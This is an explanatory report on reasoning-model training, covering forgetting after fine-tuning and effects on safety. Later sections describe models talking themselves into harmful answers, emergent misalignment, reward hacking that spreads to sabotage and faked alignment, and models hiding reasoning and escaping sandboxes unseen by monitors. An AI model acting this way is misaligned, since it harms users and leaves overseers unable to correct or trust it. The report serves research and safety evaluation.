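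| Model or training data | Politics and law | Finance and business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public reasoning data only | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| With the first plans | 67.4 | 68.8 |
| With the improved traces (DeepWriter-8B) | 70.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 73.4 |

The search added about 3 points in each field. The larger difference from the first row is partly due to the good writing in the examples, which the public data lacked. Claude 3.7 judged how well the responses met each task's requirements, so the scores don't show whether a contract would hold up in court or a financial forecast was sound.

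Gunjal and colleagues also describe General-Reasoner, a model trained with GRPO on 200,000 questions from finance, physics, policy and other subjects. It gained about 10 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, but that overall gain doesn't show how much it improved in finance.

### Quantum field theory

Some open-ended physics problems can be rewritten so that a program can check the answers. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for the theory that underlies particle physics. Correct derivations can end in formulas that look different but are equivalent, so the model has to write its result as a Python function. A program runs the function, typically on five inputs, and compares the outputs with those of a reference solution, allowing a difference of one millionth. To test a longer derivation, a problem may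 ask for one coefficient in the final formula.

Google's Gemini models wrote the training problems, and Woodward and colleagues kept those that passed a quality review and that GPT-5 could solve. They then trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 1,000 easy problems. One copy learned by GRPO, and another by fine-tuning on correct traces from a larger Qwen model. The table gives the share of attempts that were correct:

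| Test | Before | SFT | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New synthetic problems, easy | 39.4 | 58.4 | 54.1 |
| New synthetic problems, medium | 26.7 | 45.4 | 43.2 |
| New synthetic problems, hard | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Textbook and course problems | 8.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| Problems from physics papers | 19.1 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| TPBench, a private set by physicists | 25.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |

Fine-tuning did better on easy and medium problems like those in the training set, while GRPO did better on human-written problems. GRPO raised pass@5 by 8.4 points on the textbook problems but by only 0.8 points on TPBench, so on TPBench it mainly made the model more reliable.

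The checks were strict, but some of the synthetic problems revealed part of the method in their notes on notation. Woodward and colleagues discovered this only after the GRPO run, and correcting the test problems lowered the trained model's score from about 60% to 54%.

In wrong answers to the 20 problems on which GRPO had helped most, factual errors, including misremembered physics and misread questions, fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong answer, while mathematical errors stayed about as frequent. GRPO probably taught the model few new facts, but made it more reliable at recalling facts it had previously recalled only some of the time.

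## What abilities can narrow reasoning training damage?

Training a reasoning model on a new task can weaken abilities it already had. When the loss is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own cases will probably check whether the model got better at those cases, but it may not check whether the model can still reply in a patient's language or point out that a record lacks the information needed for an answer.

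Training can be narrow in its data, its reward or its format. Data from a single subject gives the model no practice at anything else. A reward based only on the final answer gives no credit for following the rest of a request or for declining to guess. If every example contains a long reasoning trace, the model may learn to reason at length about questions that don't need it. Many training runs are narrow in all three ways, so only controlled experiments can separate the causes of any damage.

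### Following instructions

Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on mathematics lowered a model's IFEval score, but IFEval contains little mathematics, so the model might simply have been out of its element. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, therefore attached instructions to mathematics problems, such as using no commas or writing only in lowercase. Their test, MathIF, has 420 problems with one to three instructions each, and a program checks whether the response obeys them all. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics:

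| Training | Obeyed every instruction | Mathematics score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% | 13.6 |
| SFT on traces from QwQ-32B | 7.9% | 23.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format reward | 14.5% | 24.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the number of problems on which the model followed every instruction from 67 to 33. Reinforcement learning alone did less damage. A format reward, given when the model marked off its reasoning, prevented most of the loss but also reduced the gain in mathematics.

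The starting model followed few instructions, so it had little of this ability to lose. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in eight popular models that other developers had fine-tuned on mathematical traces. The models' average MathIF score fell from 50.1% to 21.3%, and their average IFEval score fell from 71.3% to 52.7%.

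Fu and colleagues also tested trace length separately. They gave DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model more reinforcement learning, with the same problems and reward each time, and changed only the maximum length of a response:

| Maximum length in tokens | Obeyed every instruction | Mathematics score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | 19.0% | 28.7 |
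| 2,000 | 16.4% | 36.3 |
| 4,000 | 16.9% | 40.0 |
| 8,000 | 14.3% | 39.8 |

The difference between the shortest and longest limits is only 20 problems, but it fits the explanation that a longer trace puts more text between the instruction and the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction at the end of the trace, the rate at which Qwen3-32B obeyed every instruction rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

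Training on narrow data outside mathematics can do similar damage. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models to estimate nutritional values from meal descriptions in English. The models recognised 98.8% of requests unrelated to food before training, but only 22.6% afterwards, and one responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. When the meal description was in another language, they replied in that language only 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%. A hospital model trained only on English referral letters could fail in the same way.

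These results date from October 2026, so the problem remains for anyone who fine-tunes an open model. But the study's smaller mathematics models all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model. The study doesn't show that the leading models of 2026 follow instructions badly. The developers of those models can also train them on much broader data.

### Saying "I don't know"

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn a reward of 0, guessing is always the better policy. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05.

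In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On word problems that have no answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those. OpenAI's o3-mini had made them by deleting or blurring information in ordinary problems. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

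| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable word problems, declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, declined | 9% | 99% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500, correct | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023 competition, correct | 57% | 50% |

The remedy clearly works on the problem it targets. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but the 99% score is weak evidence for that. All their answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The right proportion of unanswerable problems also varies by model. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model barely changed with 10% and needed about 30%.

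A hospital could add training cases that lack a necessary test result and reward the model for pointing that out. It would also need to test the model on complete records, in case it starts declining to answer those too.

Declining to answer and recalling facts are separate abilities. R1 scored higher than V3 on SimpleQA, so reasoning training doesn't have to weaken factual recall. The reluctance to abstain seems to persist, judging by the Qwen models in *Knowing When to Abstain*, though that study compared two modes of the same model rather than a model before and after training.

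### Needless reasoning on easy questions

*CODA* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO often answers simple school maths problems with long narratives that restate the problem and discuss irrelevant details. One such problem says that Danny found 65 wrappers and 5 bottle caps at the park, gives the size of his collection, and asks how many more wrappers than bottle caps he found, which takes one subtraction. A version of the model that learned to match its effort to the difficulty usually goes straight to the calculation.

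On a trivial question, a reasoning model can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as an ordinary model for very little gain, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Researchers call this overthinking. If a question lacks a premise, the model may detect this early and still keep generating guesses about what the user meant.

A reward based only on the final answer does not penalise extra tokens. In the length experiment by Fu and colleagues, raising the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens left the mathematics score unchanged at about 40.

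Overthinking remains common in 2026. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after settling on their final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured overthinking ratios of 41% to 74% across six models. The ratio was highest on MATH-500, but overthinking lowered accuracy there by only 1.8 points, compared with 17.0 points on GPQA Diamond.

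Some of this text is unavoidable, because it's impossible to know in advance whether a check will find a mistake. But a company that pays by the token could save up to half the cost of reasoning by stopping the model soon after its answer stops changing.

### Fewer distinct solutions

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's attempts more alike, as the falls in pass@k measured by Yue and colleagues suggest. Lee and colleagues found a slight fall in majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500, which is also consistent with a model repeating the same mistake more often, although a majority vote doesn't measure how many distinct solutions the model produces.

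A second version of the training cut each trace short, had a smaller model continue it, and added a reward if the smaller model reached the right answer. The majority answer among 16 attempts was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and average accuracy was also slightly higher. Both versions used the same data and starting model, so the reward caused at least part of the loss.

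The narrowing still appears in experiments from 2026, though not in every model or on every test. It would matter to a hospital that asks a model for several possible diagnoses or treats agreement between repeated answers as a sign of reliability.

### Why fine-tuning makes a model forget

SFT trains a model to write text from other sources, which can include text it would almost never write itself. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already writes at least occasionally, so it tends to change the model less. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, on prompts from the new task.

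Suppose a model can answer a question correctly in its own style or in the style of the training examples:

| Response | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, in the model's own style | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Correct, in the examples' style | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Divergence from the original model | 0 | 0.64 | 1.76 |

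Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both reach 96% accuracy. Reinforcement learning moves probability from wrong answers to right ones and keeps the balance between the two styles. SFT also replaces the model's style, which nearly triples the divergence.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this divergence largely determines how much a model forgets. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. At similar levels of new skill, copies trained with SFT had lost much more of their earlier ability than those trained with reinforcement learning, even though the reinforcement learning omitted the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

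For a more precise test, they trained a small network to label images of digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different sets of labels were correct. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a second task, recognising clothes. The size of the change in its parameters accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. When they chose the correct labels closest to what the network already produced, it forgot even less with SFT than with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the training data matters more than the algorithm. In the language models, the divergence accounted for less of the variation in forgetting, at 71%.

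Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found a large gap. These are the changes, in percentage points, after training on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Model and method | Gain on MMLU | Average loss on other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT | 9.4 | 14.6 |
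| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 8.4 | 0.2 |

Removing GRPO's drift penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty can't be the main reason GRPO causes less forgetting than SFT. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or none when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training text has to be updated as the model changes.

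### Is SFT really the problem?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the Llama experiment using a lower learning rate and smaller batches for SFT. SFT then matched GRPO's gain on MMLU, and the model forgot almost nothing. When they trained a Qwen model to use tools, similar changes lowered its performance on the new skill by 1 point but preserved 9 points of earlier ability.

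Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and reported that the model learned less. But they compared only two rates in that experiment, while Joshi and colleagues tried 21 combinations of settings for each task. Aggressive settings may therefore partly explain many reports of forgetting after SFT, including Huan and colleagues' report.

The divergence is not always a reliable guide either. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, as expected, but on biomedical questions it often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. Each comparison had only six data points, so this result casts doubt on the relationship but doesn't refute it.

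Training on a model's own text is probably a safer default because it protects earlier abilities over a wider range of settings, but careful SFT can often do nearly as well. Joshi and colleagues tested chemistry questions, tool use and bar exam questions, and it isn't clear that their result holds for training on very long traces.

### Remedies for a hospital or company

The remedy that needs the fewest resources is to choose the training settings by testing old abilities as well as the new one. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the change in the parameters predicted severe forgetting. They instead start with small batches, lower the learning rate if earlier abilities fall by more than 2 points, and raise it otherwise. With four runs per task instead of 21, this method found the best settings for chemistry and tool use and came within 3 points of the best on the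 bar exam. They could also replace nine tests of earlier abilities with three. A hospital should add its own tests, such as replying to patients in other languages.

Another remedy is to mix in general data, as DeepSeek did with about 200,000 general examples for R1, or to replay data similar to that used in earlier training. In the simplified mathematical model in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), SFT on new data alone eventually removes the old behaviour, but if a tenth of the data is old examples, a tenth of that behaviour remains. A real model can probably do better, because the prompt usually shows which behaviour the user wants.

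*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined replay with a penalty on KL divergence. The model learned the new task as well as with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. Making the penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced what the model learned. The ordinary fine-tuning caused a great deal of forgetting even though it used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so using LoRA doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its earlier abilities.

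*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead changes how much each token counts in training, to limit the damage from examples that contradict something the model is confident about. Ordinary SFT on medical data lowered the average score on general tests from 86.1 to 81.3. With the adaptive method, it fell only to 84.5, and scores on medical tests were slightly better. This method could suit a hospital that has no general data to mix in.

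Merging averages the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

A company can try several values of $\alpha$ without retraining. *MemSFT* (2026) lists this method among those that reduce forgetting but still trade specialist skill for general ability, and gives no single value of $\alpha$ that avoids the trade-off. The company would have to measure both abilities at each value.

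On-policy distillation normally needs a stronger teacher, which a hospital may not have. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model that sees the expert's answer, which the student doesn't. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) compared this with SFT on medical data, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | Medical test | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of five earlier abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
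| None | 35% | 69% | 92% | 60% |
| SFT | 45% | 61% | 36% | 35% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 47% | 55% | 74% | 50% |

Self-distillation preserved far more mathematics but less of the general knowledge that MMLU tests, and the model still lost 10 points on average. Joshi and colleagues found that it had no clear advantage over well-tuned SFT on chemistry or tool use. On bar exam questions, it gained more than SFT (26.7 points versus 23.3) and lost less elsewhere (5.4 versus 9.9). It therefore seems most worth trying when careful SFT still causes substantial forgetting.

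A company that has already fine-tuned a model can keep the original and use both. Tang and colleagues give the fine-tuned model's response to the original model, which then writes the final answer. For the mathematics models, this raised the IFEval score from 52.7% to 69.8%, close to the 71.3% scored before fine-tuning, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 56.0% to 53.8%. The nutrition models again recognised 98.0% of requests that weren't about food. However, every question requires running two models, and Tang and colleagues instruct the original to accept the fine-tuned model's response unless it finds a concrete error, so a plausible mistake about a patient could still appear in the final answer.

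## Does reasoning training weaken safety behaviour?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or violence. Training a model to reason can weaken these refusals, just as it can weaken instruction following. Researchers have also found stranger effects, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example begins to misbehave in general. People often run four findings together that rest on different experiments:

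| Finding | What the model trains on |
| --- | --- |
| Lost refusals | Harmless reasoning data |
| Emergent misalignment | Deliberately bad answers on one subject |
| Reward hacking that spreads | Tasks on which the model learns to cheat |
| Subliminal learning | Harmless-looking text from a teacher with some unusual trait |

Only the evidence that models refuse harmful requests less often comes from training on ordinary mathematics and code. The evidence on emergent misalignment and on reward hacking that spreads to other behaviour comes from training with flawed data or a flawed reward, so it doesn't show that normal mathematical or medical training makes a model misaligned.

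### R1's safety results

DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 on 1,120 questions about 28 kinds of risk, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or a bare refusal, and more than 95% of a sample of its labels matched human ones. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these percentages of unsafe replies:

| Questions | V3 | R1 | R1 with DeepSeek's filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 20.3 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
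| Illegal behaviour | 17.3 | 28.9 | 6.6 |
| Harm to people | 17.5 | 32.5 | 13.0 |
| Ethics | 13.1 | 16.9 | 6.9 |
| All questions | 17.6 | 25.2 | 8.5 |
| All questions, with jailbreaks | 36.4 | 85.9 | 4.3 |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. R1 was far more vulnerable to jailbreaks than V3, and the filter stopped them mainly by refusing 87.3% of the requests.

The filter is separate from the model. It compares each message with a list of keywords, then has V3 review the flagged conversations and decide whether to withdraw the reply. A hospital that downloads R1 and runs it on its own computers has no filter unless it builds one, as DeepSeek advises.

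Without the filter, R1's 28.9% on questions about illegal behaviour was the worst result of the six models compared. DeepSeek's statement that R1 does exceptionally well on these questions is true only with the filter.

The differences were smaller on other tests. On six public safety benchmarks, R1 without the filter averaged 85.9% and V3 averaged 91.5%, but almost all of the gap came from HarmBench. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score there to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Across 50 languages, R1 scored 74.2% and V3 scored 75.3%.

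R1 gave more unsafe replies than V3, even though its last training stage included a safety reward from a reward model trained on 106,000 labelled examples. The comparison can't show that learning to reason caused the gap, because the two models differ in much of their training after the shared base model.

### Refusals before and after harmless training

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared reasoning models with the models they were built from, using 313 clearly harmful requests. The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. The reasoning models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and included DeepSeek's distilled models.

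Those rates may be somewhat high for normal use. Yong and Bach counted answers as unsafe if they scored 2 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5, a fairly low threshold, and they fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, far fewer than many of these models usually write.

The most convincing case is s1.1-7B, because it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, and training on only 1,000 science and puzzle problems removed most of those refusals. Yong and Bach searched the training data for the phrases the model later used to justify its harmful answers and found none.

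They also report the problem in models trained only by reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues trained one of these from a base model that had never been trained as an assistant. The base model rarely refused requests to begin with, so this case can't show whether reinforcement learning erodes refusals as easily as supervised fine-tuning does.

The models could still recognise the requests as harmful. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time. But in many of the traces, the model noted the danger and then attributed to the user an innocent purpose that the user had not mentioned. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It accounted for 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model, so many of the unsafe answers had some other cause.

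To find out whether these sentences mattered, the researchers examined s1.1-7B's internal activity and identified one pattern associated with complying and another associated with seeing a request as harmful. After a self-jailbreaking sentence, the compliance measure rose by 3.1 and the perceived-harm measure fell by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, the measures barely changed (−0.2 for compliance and +0.1 for perceived harm). Artificially strengthening the perceived-harm pattern made the model refuse again.

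This kind of damage can occur without training on long traces. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two ordinary chat models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems substantially weakened their refusals, though less than training on harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts a late step in the network that turns a judgement of harm into a refusal. If the judgement survives, that would explain why the models in Yong and Bach's tests could still recognise harmful requests, and why developers can restore refusals with little data.

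### Bad advice on one subject

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested how widely it occurs.

The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then gave the copies 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour. One prompt asked for ten ways to make money quickly, and a copy trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

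Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every subject, while correct answers caused none. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a concern in medicine because they are also harder to find. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct health advice with subtly wrong advice, 25% wrong answers was enough to cause mild misalignment, compared with 75% for code.

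They then repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, using reinforcement learning. A model judge rewarded insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. The models became more misaligned as training went on, and some wrote in their reasoning traces that they were playing a "bad boy" character. A reward score carries far less information than a full example answer, so the models can't simply have copied a bad character from the training text. They more likely had a general idea of one from pretraining.

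Evidence from GPT-4o's internal activity supports this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. One feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. A model can presumably learn to give bad advice by becoming more like such a character, which also changes how it answers other questions.

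The effect does not always occur. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary conversation. One, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 18% of the time. The other five, including both models trained on bad medical advice, did so at negligible rates. The low rates may be due to the models' small size (8 or 9 billion parameters) as well as the ordinary conversations.

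Datasets of reasoning traces often contain mistakes too, and OpenThoughts deliberately kept its wrong answers. But the answers in these experiments were made wrong on purpose, so the results give little reason to think that unintended errors in R1's traces would make a student model behave maliciously. Someone who deliberately added false medical advice to a hospital's training data could do more harm.

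### Cheating that spreads

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also start to behave badly elsewhere. R1's reward hacking during training raises this possibility, but DeepSeek reports only that the hacking hurt programming results.

Anthropic tested the idea directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' goals, and attempt to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts fixed its behaviour in chat-like tests, but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other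 misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. The other misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on whether the model treated cheating as wrong.

OpenAI's result was milder. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive, made up more information and undermined oversight more often. The feature linked to dubious characters also became more active.

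Both experiments made cheating more common than a careful developer would allow, so they show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. They matter for reasoning models because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the verifier accepts. A mathematics checker that compares final answers leaves little room for cheating, while a weak set of software tests or an incomplete medical rubric leaves more.

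### Traits passed on through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that never mentions them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. A student model is fine-tuned on the numbers alone.
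4. Asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers along the lines of "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues reported the same effect with reasoning traces, including traces from misaligned teachers. Synthetic mathematics data could therefore carry an unwanted trait even if every answer in it were correct.

However, Cloud and colleagues did not see hidden traits pass from teacher to student when the two had different base models. R1 should therefore not have passed such traits to the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from it. The risk would be greater within DeepSeek's own process, because R1-Zero and Dev2 wrote training data for new copies of their own base model. In self-distillation, the teacher and student also share a base model.

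The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only parameters added to the model. The effect has appeared most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Researchers can fine-tune these models only through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. Researchers have also found the effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. If LoRA is the cause, full fine-tuning should carry much less risk.

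### Does a trace show how the model reached its answer?

A doctor who gets a drug recommendation from a reasoning model can often read the model's reasoning trace too. The doctor can check the trace's medical claims against the patient's record. The trace also appears to explain why the model chose the drug, but that explanation is much harder to confirm.

Reasoning traces influence answers. Replacing one sentence changed the internal activity of s1.1-7B, and Thapa and colleagues found that planting a wrong suggestion at the start of a response made most of the medical models they tested less accurate. But a trace can leave out what decided the answer, or contain an error that made no difference to it. How natural a trace sounds is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, since DeepSeek edited R1's early examples for style.

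Suppose a model recommends a low dose and its trace cites the patient's poor kidney function. The doctor agrees with the reason and accepts the dose. If the model had instead recalled the dose from a similar exam question, it might recommend the same low dose to the next patient, who has healthy kidneys and needs more. Reading the first trace would have falsely reassured the doctor. A better check is to change the kidney result in the prompt and run the model again. If the dose stays the same, the model probably didn't base it on kidney function.

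### Monitoring in late 2026

Developers face a similar problem when they monitor AI agents. They often use a second model to read an agent's actions, its trace or both, and stop the agent if something looks wrong. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile.

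In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a reassuring limitation, since a model that can't choose what appears in its trace will find it hard to hide a plan there. However, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data, which R1's method combines, can both increase a model's control over its trace. It also found that base models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect indicators, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces.

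The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its own results on 2 December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, AISI tested three things:

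- **Reasoning without a trace.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.
- **Control over the trace.** Recent models were better at leaving out particular content when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.
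- **Avoiding a monitor.** Models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% figure comes from AISI's tests of a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It excludes runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the model's runs. If the refusal rate was similar in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

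AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The tests involved leading models working as agents, not small medical models answering questions, but they suggest that a hospital shouldn't rely only on reading the trace as a safeguard, particularly as it moves to newer models.

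### Countermeasures and their limits

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on its original 1,000 problems plus 50 examples of reasoning about whether to answer a risky request. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking sentence in the reasoning trace, so the extra examples mostly taught the model to respond safely despite such sentences. The main tests were in English. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) also used selected safety examples to repair refusals in DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model can add such examples at very little cost.

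Correct data prevents emergent misalignment and can also reverse it. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead cut the score to 0.5%, but that copy remained more likely to write insecure code. Some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after longer training. Ordinary tests can miss a problem while it is small. With only 5% bad examples in the data, the misalignment score was still 0%, but the feature linked to dubious characters had already become more active.

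Good data early in training seems to offer little protection against bad data later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in its content about AI. Some behaved much better than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three sets of bad examples. Filtering for content can't remove subliminal signals, because the content shows no sign of them. Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's should help, but on-policy distillation works best when the two share a base model.

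**Training on reasons.** Developers want training that makes a model behave well in situations nobody anticipated. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training cases were very different. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

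Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training improves little beyond its own test. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is now working on monitors that read a model's internal activity, partly because it expects reasoning traces to reveal less. A hospital should therefore test refusals, along with the model's other earlier abilities, after each round of fine-tuning.
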